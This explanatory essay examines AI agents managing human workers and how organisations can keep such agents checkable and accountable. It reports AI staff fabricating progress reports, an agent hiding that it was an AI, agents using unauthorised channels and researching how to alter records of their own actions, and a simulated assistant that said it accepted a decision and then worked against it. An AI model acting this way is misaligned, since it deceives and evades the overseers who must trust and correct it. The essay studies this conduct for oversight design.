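Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 with an AI manager called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Mona advertised for baristas, read their CVs, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. The baristas make the coffee and serve the customers.

Mona's best-known mistakes were in ordering. According to Andon Labs' account, which Willison (2026) quotes, it bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also tried to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

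The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* quotes one of them, Kajetan Grzelczak, telling the news agency AFP that ordering "isn't really her strong suit". He sounds more amused than Carson. The shelf also gives the workers a simple record of their manager's mistakes, which few people would dare to keep if a human manager could sack them for it.

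UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* reports that the café made more than $5,700 in sales in its first weeks and had spent much of its initial budget of more than $21,000. A large part of this money went on setting up, and most new cafés spend heavily before they earn much. So the figures are weak evidence of how well Mona manages the café. Judging that would require comparing it with a similar café under a human manager over at least a year.

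### An AI company hires a person

The journalist Evan Ratliff founded a start-up, HurumoAI, in which AI agents filled nearly every post. He described the results in WIRED in 2025 and in his podcast, *Shell Game*. The AI staff forgot assignments and made up progress reports. In one phone call, the AI chief technology officer told him about completed user testing and a large improvement in the app's speed on mobile phones, neither of which had happened.

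An invented report does more damage in a company than in a conversation with a chatbot, because others base their plans on it. If the AI head of marketing relies on a false report that testing is complete, it may announce a launch date and ask a freelancer to prepare for it, and the freelancer then works on launching a product that doesn't exist yet.

HurumoAI later took on a human contractor, Julia, to handle its social media. In Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026), Ratliff watches from behind the scenes and worries about when to intervene. He had expected a difficult start, but the episode description says he was unprepared for how badly it went. One contractor in a podcast is very thin evidence, and the host needs a good story. But Ratliff's dilemma is realistic, because helping Julia limits what he can learn about how the AI would have managed her, while she has a worse time at work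 if he holds back. Andon Labs had the same problem with Luna, and its staff eventually intervened.

### Hiring strangers by the task

Luna's workers at least knew where to find Andon Labs. On RentAHuman, a website that opened in early 2026, AI agents can search for people and pay them to do single tasks, such as collecting a parcel or taking a photograph. The agents can connect to the site through the Model Context Protocol, as they would to software.

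*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines 303 tasks from the site. Software posted 99 of them, about a third, and people seem to have posted the rest through the ordinary website. This split only roughly separates AI tasks from human ones, since a person may have told the software precisely what to post, and an AI may have written a task that a person pasted in.

Some of the tasks were abusive. They involved credential or referral fraud, impersonation, getting past identity checks, gathering information about places or people, and manipulating social media. The typical payment was $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules, applied afterwards, flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, only one of them wrongly, so about one task in six should have been fairly easy for the site to catch.

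The sample is much larger than one shop, but it comes from one new website and shows what people and software asked for, not what workers agreed to do. It also doesn't show that AI agents came up with the abuse themselves, since a person who wants a stranger to pass an identity check can ask for that without an AI. Software makes it easier to post many such requests, and it can split a request into parts that each look harmless, like the photographs of the jeweller's shop in the previous section.

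The site offers an honest worker paid work without an application or interview, which some people will prefer to a regular shift under any manager. But she may have no way to find out who wants the photograph.

### Failures of memory and failures of judgement

Andon Labs attributes Luna's slowness mainly to poor memory. It argues that current AI agents follow direct instructions well but lose track of earlier decisions and rarely act without a prompt. If memory were the whole problem, it would be fairly easy to fix, because ordinary software can store a handbook and count late arrivals. The other cases suggest that memory is only part of the problem.

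| What went wrong | Would a better memory have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Luna lost the attendance policy | Yes, or a program that counts late arrivals |
| Luna scheduled nobody for the second day | Probably, since a simple check would find an empty shift |
| Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove | Partly, if it had a list of the equipment |
| Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven | No |
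| Luna withheld from applicants that it was an AI | No |
| Luna changed its recommendation after a leading question | No |
| HurumoAI's AI staff invented progress | No |

The attendance policy applied only to unexcused late arrivals, and Luna had excused the worker's one after another. Even with a perfect memory, Luna could have quoted the policy correctly and still concluded that the worker had not broken it. A human manager would probably notice after a week or two that excusing the late arrivals had made the rule meaningless.

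Better memory could make some failures worse. If the AI chief technology officer at HurumoAI had saved its invented test results in the company's records, every other AI agent would have remembered them. The same applies to the claim that Luna's worker had already had several conversations about lateness. A good record would show who made the claim and when, but Luna would still have to decide whether to ask the worker about it before recommending dismissal.

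Newer models may have better judgement too. Claudius ran its shop better after an upgrade, and most of these cases involve models that their developers have since replaced. But "no issue" came from Fable 5, a stronger model than the one that handled the dismissal, so a more capable model isn't automatically a firmer manager. The charity could test this before it gives an AI coordinator any say over its volunteers, by writing up a few old disputes without their outcomes and running each one twice, once with a hint from the manager and once without.

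## How can people keep an AI coordinator checkable?

An AI coordinator is checkable if people can inspect its decisions, test them against evidence and reverse them without unacceptable losses. Luna met only part of this standard. Andon Labs could read its logs, but the file contained no evidence of the earlier conversations that led Luna to recommend dismissal, and a dismissal is hard to reverse.

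Suppose the meal charity has grown to employ 30 cooks and drivers. Its AI coordinator schedules and pays them, and makes about 1,000 decisions a week. Most are small, such as who takes which route or whether two people may swap shifts. The manager can't read them all, but she has several other ways to keep the AI in check. Each prevents a different failure, but takes time, requires money or makes the AI less useful.

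### A written mandate

A mandate is a written statement of what an AI coordinator may decide, spend and order, and what it must refer to a person. Without one, the AI has to guess what it is allowed to do. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes some of the instructions that Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper, Claudius, in 2025. Anthropic told Claudius that it owned a vending machine, that it should generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also gave Claudius a rough limit on stock. The quoted lines contain no rule about hiring people, which a later version of Claudius tried to do without authority.

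A vague goal also lets people get dishonest results without asking for them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes research in which people sought more cheating from a machine when they could set it a general goal than when they had to spell out what it should do. The AI models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were also far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. The most effective safeguard was a strongly worded ban on cheating in the particular task, though such bans are less well tested on newer models. For the charity, this suggests a rule against paying anyone for fewer hours than they worked, which is easier to apply than a rule to be fair.

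The charity's mandate might read as follows.

> **Purpose.** Schedule and pay our 30 cooks and drivers so that clients get their meals, nobody works hours they have not agreed to, and everyone receives the right pay on Friday. If these aims conflict, ask the manager. If she is away, ask the treasurer.
>
> **You decide alone:**
> - shifts within the hours each person has agreed to, at least seven days ahead
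> - swaps that both people have accepted
> - wages at the contract rate, for hours that both the worker and the kitchen log confirm, up to £600 a person and £12,000 a week in total
> - food orders from listed suppliers, up to £150 each and £2,000 a week
>
> **You propose, and the manager decides:**
> - payments above these limits, and any hours in dispute
> - changes to a shift at less than seven days' notice, unless the worker agrees
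> - new rules for staff, and formal warnings
> - hiring, dismissal, pay cuts and lasting reductions in anyone's hours
>
> **You may never:**
> - pay anyone for fewer hours than they worked
> - change a worker's bank details
> - claim to be a person, or tell anyone something the records contradict
> - give someone worse shifts because they refused a task or appealed
> - alter past records, change this mandate, or give yourself or another AI agent more access
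>
> **Anything else** is a proposal. If the manager does not reply, the answer is no.
>
> This mandate ends after six months unless the trustees renew it.

Writing the mandate might take a day or two, and somebody has to revise it when the work changes. The rule about "anything else" covers the gaps, though it leads to some trivial questions. The software should also show the AI coordinator the mandate every time it makes a decision, so that it can't forget the rules as Luna forgot its attendance policy.

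### Limits on money and access

The AI coordinator may misread its mandate or ignore it, but it can't spend money that the bank refuses to release. The charity could give it an account that holds only the current week's wages and food budget, and that pays only people on a list the treasurer controls. The account needs a weekly limit as well as a limit on each payment, because 100 food orders of £150 come to £15,000.

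The same reasoning applies to information. In January 2026 Singapore published a framework for organisations that use AI agents. The official announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind. A summary on the legal website Mondaq includes the advice to give AI agents only the tools and data they need. The charity's AI coordinator needs the drivers' availability but not the trustees' emails.

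The AI coordinator may still gain access in a way that nobody intended. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorised channel and researched ways to alter the records of their own actions. The charity should therefore have somebody test what the coordinator can access, as well as read its list of permissions.

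Tight limits sometimes block a sensible action. If the fridge fails on a Saturday, the AI coordinator can't order a £900 replacement, and the food will spoil unless someone with authority answers the phone.

### Approval graded by stakes and reversibility

At three minutes each, approving all 1,000 decisions would take the manager 50 hours a week. In its framework, Singapore's regulator IMDA instead asks for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. The charity could sort its decisions like this.

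| | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | Swapping two shifts next week: the AI coordinator goes ahead | Telling a client that lunch will be late: it goes ahead, in wording the manager has approved |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | Replanning every route for next month: it tells the manager and waits a day for objections | Dismissing a driver: nothing happens until the manager agrees |

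People can easily misjudge which decisions are reversible. If a charity cuts a worker's pay, it can repay the money later, but by then the worker may have missed a rent payment. Tomašev and colleagues count drafting an email as reversible and sending it to an outsider as irreversible.

The manager also has to decide when the AI coordinator no longer needs approval for a task. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently. An AI that calculates a worker's pay correctly 98% of the time is capable of the task. But if it pays 30 workers each week and its errors are unrelated, it will pay at least one of them wrongly in about 45% of weeks. So a long run of correct pay calculations is a better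 reason to drop approval than an impressive demonstration.

Approval prevents irreversible harm, but it delays decisions, and an overloaded manager may approve proposals without checking them. IMDA therefore also recommends regular audits of the human oversight. The trustees could do this by planting a few errors among the proposals to see whether the manager catches them. Fixed checkpoints also miss unforeseen problems. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in uncertain conditions people should step in as problems arise, which requires the AI coordinator to raise cases that the checkpoints don't cover.

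### A record of each decision

When a driver complains in June about a shift in April, the manager needs to know what the AI coordinator knew in April. If she asks it in June, it may produce a plausible explanation from what it knows now. A record made at the time prevents this. An entry might read:

> Tuesday, 9.14. I offered Thursday's north route to Dan rather than Priya because it takes three hours and she already has 31 this week, against a limit of 32. The evidence is her signed hours form and the rota. I used my power to assign shifts within agreed hours. I also considered splitting the route.

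The manager can compare the entry with Priya's form. If the evidence is something a person told the AI coordinator, the entry should name that person so that others can ask them about it. The AI coordinator should be able to add corrections but not change or delete old entries.

Storage is cheap, but these records reduce contributors' privacy somewhat. A thousand entries a week about 30 people soon add up to a detailed account of their lives, including illnesses and family emergencies. The charity should restrict who can read the records and delete routine entries once the time for appeals and audits has passed.

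### Stated reasons and actual reasons

The facts in the entry are easier to check than the reason given for the decision. A language model writes an explanation the way it writes everything else, by producing words that fit the text so far, so the explanation is not guaranteed to match what led to the decision. People also give reasons that are not their real ones, sometimes without realising it.

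An AI's statement about what it will do can be equally misleading. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which Anthropic researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 play an office assistant called Atlas. Atlas found signs that a new AI model had failed a safety test and told the company's fictional chief executive, who decided to release the model anyway. Atlas replied that it respected his decision. It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it passed the evidence to a junior employee and helped her leak it. Maury Shenk, who runs an AI alignment company, told the Bureau that researchers can set up such scenarios to get a particular outcome. The simulation is poor evidence of how often this would happen in a real office, but it does show that an AI can say it respects a decision and then work against it.

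The manager can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the AI coordinator gives a driver called Sara fewer shifts and records as its reason that she lives far from the kitchen. In a copy of the system, the manager changes Sara's address to one next door to the kitchen and runs the same decision 20 times, because the AI may answer differently each time. If Sara still gets fewer shifts, distance was probably not the main reason. If her shifts return when the manager deletes the note that she refused a task in March, the AI coordinator has probably been penalising her for refusing.

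This takes too long to do for every decision, but it is worth doing when somebody alleges discrimination or retaliation. Stated reasons are still useful because they give the manager something specific to test.

### Confirmation from another source

Even an honest record of decisions may be wrong about what happened next. HurumoAI's AI staff reported user testing that had never taken place. To catch such errors, the charity has to check completed work against a source that the AI coordinator doesn't write. The bank statement shows whether all 30 people received their wages, and a client can say whether lunch arrived. A second AI agent can't confirm the work by reading the first one's log, because the log only repeats the claim being checked.

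An ordinary program can quickly compare the bank's payments with the signed hours every Friday. Phoning clients takes longer, and some will find it a nuisance, so a volunteer might call five a week, chosen at random.

### How many decisions to read

Suppose 10 of the week's 1,000 decisions are faulty. If the manager reads *n* of them at random, the chance that her sample includes at least one faulty decision is very nearly

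1 − (1 − *n*/1,000)¹⁰.

| Decisions read | Chance of finding at least one faulty decision | Faulty decisions found, on average | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 | 2.5 hours |
| 100 | 65% | 1 | 5 hours |
| 250 | 94% | 2.5 | 12.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 100% | 10 | 50 hours |

These figures assume she recognises every fault she reads. If she recognises only 70% of them, her chance falls to about 30% with 50 decisions and 85% with 250.

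Checking a sample of decisions can show that an AI coordinator makes mistakes, but it is a poor way to find them all. If ten of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a manager who reads a random 250 will probably find at least one mistake, but on average she will miss seven or eight. This may be acceptable if the mistakes are slightly long routes, but not if one is an unfair dismissal, which her sample has only a one-in-four chance of including. Somebody should therefore read every dismissal and pay cut before it takes effect, and the manager can sample the routine decisions.

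Small samples are more likely to catch faults that persist. If the AI coordinator makes ten faulty decisions every week, a manager who reads 50 decisions a week has an 87% chance of finding at least one faulty decision within four weeks. But even if one sample of 50 contains no faults, the true fault rate could still plausibly be almost 6%.

The sample has to be random, and somebody other than the AI coordinator must draw it after the decisions are made. Otherwise the AI could select its best work, or take more care over the decisions it expects someone to read.

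### Appeal to a person

An audit can miss a fault that is obvious to the person it affects. For example, a driver knows she worked on Tuesday even if the kitchen log has no entry for her. An appeal lets her correct the mistake if she can reach a person without going through the AI coordinator.

The person who hears an appeal needs the power to change the decision and should not be the one who approved it. At the charity, the treasurer could hear appeals against decisions the manager has approved. The driver should see the record of her case and get an answer by a fixed date, and any pay cut or dismissal should wait until she has that answer. Some laws give people a right to human review, but an organisation can offer an appeal even where the law doesn't require one.

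If four people appeal each week and each appeal takes half an hour, the charity spends two hours a week on appeals. There can be many faults even when there are few appeals, because people rarely appeal when they are overpaid, and a driver who doesn't know that somebody else got the better shifts won't know to appeal. The charity still needs the random sample to find those cases.

### Contributors as a check

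Contributors often see a fault before any manager does. The driver at the door knows that the client can't bend down to pick up a meal left on the step, and the baristas in Stockholm knew that their café had no stove. Contributors can also refuse to carry out a bad instruction, so it matters whether people actually refuse an AI's instructions.

Four experiments published in 2023, with about 1,700 participants, tested this with unethical instructions. In the first, participants played a personnel officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They proposed a cut for a single parent who earned $38,500. A supervisor then told them to cut $4,151, because single parents would probably be absent more often. Some participants had a human supervisor and others had an AI program. On average, participants moved 31% of the way from their own figure to the supervisor's when the supervisor was human,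 and 24% when it was an AI. Someone who had first proposed a cut of $1,000 would have ended at about $1,980 with the human supervisor and $1,760 with the AI.

In the fourth experiment, participants believed they were recommending a real cash bonus for another participant, a single parent. The supervisor told them to keep it to eight cents. They moved their recommendations 40% of the way towards that figure when the supervisor was a person and 29% when it was an AI.

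The results only partly supported the researchers' suspicion that people obey a supervisor more if it seems able to think and feel. Participants obeyed a human supervisor with little empathy or foresight about as little as they obeyed the AI. But they did not obey an AI more when the researchers described it as having emotions and gave it a human-like voice.

Later results conflict. SWPS University reports a Polish study in which people obeyed a robot supervisor less than a human one and worked less efficiently under it. But *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) found no difference. Its 977 American participants each saw 20 ten-cent coins, which disappeared one per second. They could stop this at any time and keep the remaining coins, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed, which cost them $1.20. When ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3% obeyed it, compared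 with 63.9% when another person had.

In another set of six experiments, with 1,642 people, participants were also less willing to follow an AI supervisor's advice to behave *ethically* than a human's, apparently because they worried less about how an AI would judge them. This makes it doubtful that people resist an AI only when obeying it would hurt somebody, which might have explained the result with the coins, where nobody else gained or lost. Weaker obedience to an AI may therefore have little to do with conscience, and a charity whose drivers ignore a harmful instruction from an AI may find that they ignore a safety rule too.

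None of these experiments tested people who had worked under an AI for months and needed the wages. Even in the first experiment, participants with an AI supervisor moved about a quarter of the way towards a discriminatory pay cut. Contributors are a useful check, but an organisation can't rely on them to stop most bad instructions.

The charity can make it easier for people to refuse instructions. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that people carry out without thinking critically about them. Stating the purpose of each instruction gives people a reason to think. The manager can check that nobody loses work for refusing by comparing the shifts people were offered before and after a refusal. Some refusals will be mistaken or merely convenient, and a meal may arrive late while the manager sorts one out. The charity could ask drivers to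 phone the manager as soon as they refuse an instruction, without requiring them to prove that they are right.

### Stopping the AI and carrying on by hand

The manager needs a way to stop the AI coordinator that doesn't depend on its cooperation, because it may not obey an instruction to stop. She should be able to shut off its access to the bank, the email account and the rota within a few minutes. She also has to cancel anything already under way, such as payments scheduled for Friday and tasks it has given to other AI agents.

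If the manager stops the AI coordinator, somebody still has to get lunch to the clients. If the only copy of the rota is in the coordinator's system, stopping it may do more harm than leaving it on, so the manager will hesitate. The charity therefore needs an up-to-date copy of the rota, addresses, allergies and hours worked somewhere people can reach without the AI.

A plan for this is not much use until somebody has tried it. The manager could switch the AI coordinator off without warning for one day every three months and run the service by hand. She would record how long the shutdown took, how many meals were late and what nobody could find. The first drill might reveal that only the AI coordinator has the password for the vegetable supplier. Routes would be worse that day and some staff would get tired, but people would regularly practise work they would otherwise forget how to do. The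 copies contain medical details, so somebody has to keep them secure.

### Do the checks cancel the gain in speed?

One objection is that checking an AI coordinator could take more time than it saves. Suppose the charity needs 40 hours a week to schedule and pay 30 people by hand. If reading all 1,000 of the AI's decisions takes 50 hours, the charity would be better off without it.

Graded checks take much less time. If the AI coordinator makes ten proposals a week and each takes 20 minutes to examine, the manager spends a little over three hours on them. Reviewing a sample of 50 routine decisions takes two and a half hours, appeals take two, and confirming work, revising the mandate and running drills might average another two. The total is about ten hours, which leaves a saving of 30. These figures are invented, but they show that the time saved depends mostly on how many decisions need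 individual attention. The checks also don't delay routine decisions, because the manager reads them after they have taken effect.

Some checks may also improve the AI's work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic attributed Claudius's later financial success more to procedures and better tools than to the AI chief executive it had added. Claudius had been guessing its prices, and the new procedures made it research and calculate them. Claudius also got newer models at about the same time, so the procedures may explain only part of the improvement.

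The objection becomes stronger as the organisation grows. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems with many AI agents. Suppose the charity works in 40 towns like this one, with 40,000 decisions a week in total. If 1% of decisions are faulty in every town, a random sample of 250 still has a 92% chance of including at least one faulty decision, so the manager can find a widespread fault in the same twelve and a half hours. But if the only faulty decisions are ten in one town, the same sample has a 6% chance of including any of them.

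The number of proposals also grows with the organisation. Forty towns would produce 400 a week, and checking them would take 133 hours, or about four people's full-time work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person can be cheaper than an AI for high-consequence tasks, because of the cost of monitoring the AI. The charity might then do better to have a person in each town handle warnings and dismissals from the start, and use the AI coordinator only for the rota.

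## Who is accountable when an AI directs the work?

Suppose the charity's checks fail. A supplier runs out of the usual sauce, and the AI coordinator proposes another brand, which contains peanuts. The manager approves the new menu along with 89 other proposals. A driver delivers the meal to a client with a peanut allergy, who ends up in hospital.

The AI coordinator, the supplier, the manager and the driver all helped to cause this. The client's family will probably blame the driver, because they have met him, or the manager, because her name is on the approval. The charity is most likely to be legally liable, so it or its insurer will pay. But paying doesn't prevent another order like this one. That requires changing how the AI coordinator checks ingredients, which perhaps only the company that supplies the software can do.

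Accountability means answering for the result, and the driver can do little of that. He could lose his job over the meal, but he can't explain why the sauce changed or stop it from happening again. Blaming him would leave the charity with no one really accountable.

### When is it fair to hold somebody accountable?

It is fair to hold a person accountable for an AI's decision if she knew what was going wrong or could have found out, had the power to change it, and had enough time to do so. The manager meets the first two conditions if the proposal included the ingredients and she could reject it. But she doesn't meet the third if she had three hours to check 90 proposals and a proper check takes ten minutes, because she would have needed 15 hours.

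Tomašev and colleagues say it is crucial to find out how many AI agents one expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors. A charity that has never tried to find out has little basis for blaming its manager when she misses something. The trustees set her workload, so they should answer for it.

Lack of time doesn't always excuse the manager, though. If she had known for months that she couldn't keep up and had told nobody, she would share the blame. If she had told the trustees and they had done nothing, most of the blame would be theirs.

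### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person who works with an automated system can take the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over it. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming her protects the system, and the people who designed and run it, at her expense.

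One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, when over a third of a reactor's uranium core melted. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse.

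The operators had the power to act, but their instruments gave them the wrong information. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish argues that the focus on the operators' mistakes drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

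Blame is harder to assign in her more recent example. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and failing to deal with the complacency that monitoring a machine can cause. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She deserved some of the blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her the kind of standby job that Fitts's group warned against in 1951.

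Elish relies on a few famous accidents and the press coverage of them, so her paper shows how the wrong person can get the blame but not how often this happens. In a hybrid organisation, the people most at risk of being wrongly blamed are probably those who sign the AI's decisions and those who carry them out in front of the public.

### What happens when an AI becomes an "employee"?

People can also blame the AI. Some companies give their AI agents names and job titles and list them on the organisation chart. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that people at one manager's company responded to errors by asking why Kevin, an AI agent, had made a mistake.

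A team from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Boston University tested whether this changes how carefully people check the work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation already listed AI agents on such a chart. About a week later, the managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Every group got the same documents, but the team told some managers that an AI tool had produced them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had. The analysis covers 813 managers.

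Across all 813 participants, the description made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results, but it did make a difference among managers whose employers already listed AI agents on their organisation charts.

| Managers with AI agents on their organisation's chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score (1 is perfect) | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
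| Share of responsibility they gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Share of responsibility they gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

The managers' review score, which combines the share of errors they found with the share of their flags that were correct, fell by about 16%. They also took less responsibility and asked for more help. Asking for a second review is sensible after a poor first one, but it passes the work to a colleague. The score did not fall in the same way when managers thought a human employee had written the documents, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the result.

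The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. If 23% of the 813 were in this group, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 for each description. The descriptions also differed in more than the label. The managers had "recently started using" the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months, and people may check a newcomer's work more carefully. The human Alex had also been there for six months, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

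BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a May 2026 summary, says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, but doesn't mention that the effect was limited to one group. Companies that already list AI agents on their org charts have more reason to worry than those that don't, which have little reason to expect a change if one document carries an AI employee's name.

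Wiles and colleagues suggest pairing each AI agent with a person who is ultimately responsible for its work. This would prevent everyone from blaming the agent. But if that person can't change the agent's instructions or has no time to read its work, they will become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

### Who pays for an AI's mistake?

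A company can't avoid liability by blaming its software, at least according to a small Canadian case. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the website said they couldn't apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

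In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was compensation and the rest interest and fees.

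The tribunal found for Moffatt because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and because it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot's answer. It did not hold that a company is liable for everything its AI says, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce.

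Business Law Today points out that the decision comes from a small-claims tribunal rather than a court. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental development of earlier law on automated tools. The decision is still a good guide to what would happen if the charity's AI coordinator wrongly told a client that a meal contained no peanuts. The charity would struggle to argue that the AI, and not the charity, was responsible.

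In England and Wales, a charity that is a company normally pays its own debts, while the trustees of an unincorporated charity can be personally liable. Either way, the trustees may delegate work but must still supervise it with reasonable care. If the manager is negligent at work, the charity, as her employer, will usually be liable to the injured client, though she could still lose her job.

### When human review is only symbolic

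Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissal clearly has such effects. An employer might try to comply by having somebody approve whatever the software recommends. Uber drivers challenged a system that they said worked in much this way.

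Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud, and the company closed their accounts. Uber said that after the software flagged a driver, two employees on its risk team had to examine the case and agree. A lower court accepted in 2021 that people had made the decisions.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court found that Uber had not shown that its team in Kraków did much more than perform a symbolic act, and that nobody had spoken to those three drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver's case differed because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made human involvement plausible.

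The two employees may have examined every file carefully, but Uber produced too little evidence of it, and that evidently mattered more than the number of reviewers. For the charity, a record of a conversation with a driver before dismissal would be more useful than a second signature on the form.

In October 2023 the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €825 million. GRC Report's *Uber Faces €825 Million Fine Over Automated Driver Deactivations* says the authority found Uber had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some for persistently low ratings, without human assessment.

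A Dutch class action could extend the same rule to more routine decisions. The summons, WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber's software unlawfully decides which driver gets each ride and how much the ride pays. In a preliminary estimate, experts hired by the foundation bringing the case put the share of drivers in a Dutch dataset who ended up earning less per hour at 48%, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. If the claim succeeds, employers may need to involve people in automated decisions about shifts and pay as well as dismissals, because small losses from individual shifts can add up to thousands of euros over a year.

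### Which rules apply now?

Several newer rules are more specific than Article 22 about what people must do, but most of their requirements had not taken effect by early October 2026.

| Rule | Main requirement for AI that manages people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No decision with serious effects by software alone, with some exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Trained people with authority must oversee high-risk systems, and employers must tell workers about them | Employment duties start on 2 December 2027 |
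| EU Platform Work Directive | A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account | EU states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026 |
| California's law on dismissal | No dismissal by AI alone | Became law in September 2026 |

Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that another law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but a 2025 act relaxed this part to allow more decisions by software alone, as long as people can challenge them and get a human to intervene.

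The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire, promote or dismiss people, to monitor their performance, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits. An AI coordinator that gives the best routes to punctual drivers would probably be covered, but one that assigns work only by availability might not be. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. The Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

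The Platform Work Directive covers gig platforms such as Uber. A worker can ask for a written explanation of a decision to suspend her account or refuse to pay her, and can then have a person review the decision. The platform must answer a review request within two weeks. It must also have enough staff to oversee its software, and it may not punish them for overriding the software. Having enough staff helps give them time for oversight, so the Directive comes closest to covering all three conditions for fair accountability. The deadline for national laws is still eight weeks away, but some states had related rules before the Directive. Spain, for example, has presumed since 2021 that delivery riders who work under a platform's algorithm are employees.

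California's ban on dismissal by AI alone is the most direct response to the fear of being sacked by a machine. In 2025 the state's governor vetoed an earlier bill that would have restricted automated discipline and dismissal. Such a ban leaves open how much a person has to do, so it might not have covered the dismissal at Andon Market, which people approved.

California's privacy regulations set a more exact test, which businesses must meet from January 2027. A person counts as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The test sets no minimum review time, but someone who approves a dismissal every 30 seconds would struggle to show that she had considered anything besides the output.

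### Who is the employer when an AI hires?

Luna chose its own staff, but Andon Labs employed them. Even without a written contract, the law would probably have treated Andon Labs as the employer, because software is not a legal person and can't own money, be sued or hold a contract in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for the most advanced robots, but the EU never created one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

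An organisation can therefore be bound by an offer that none of its staff has read. Under a uniform law that nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. If somebody had accepted Claudius's offer of $10 an hour to guard the shop, a court might have asked whether that person reasonably believed the offer was genuine. The limit in Claudius's instructions would not have settled the matter, because an applicant couldn't see those instructions. A wage below the legal minimum would still have been unlawful.

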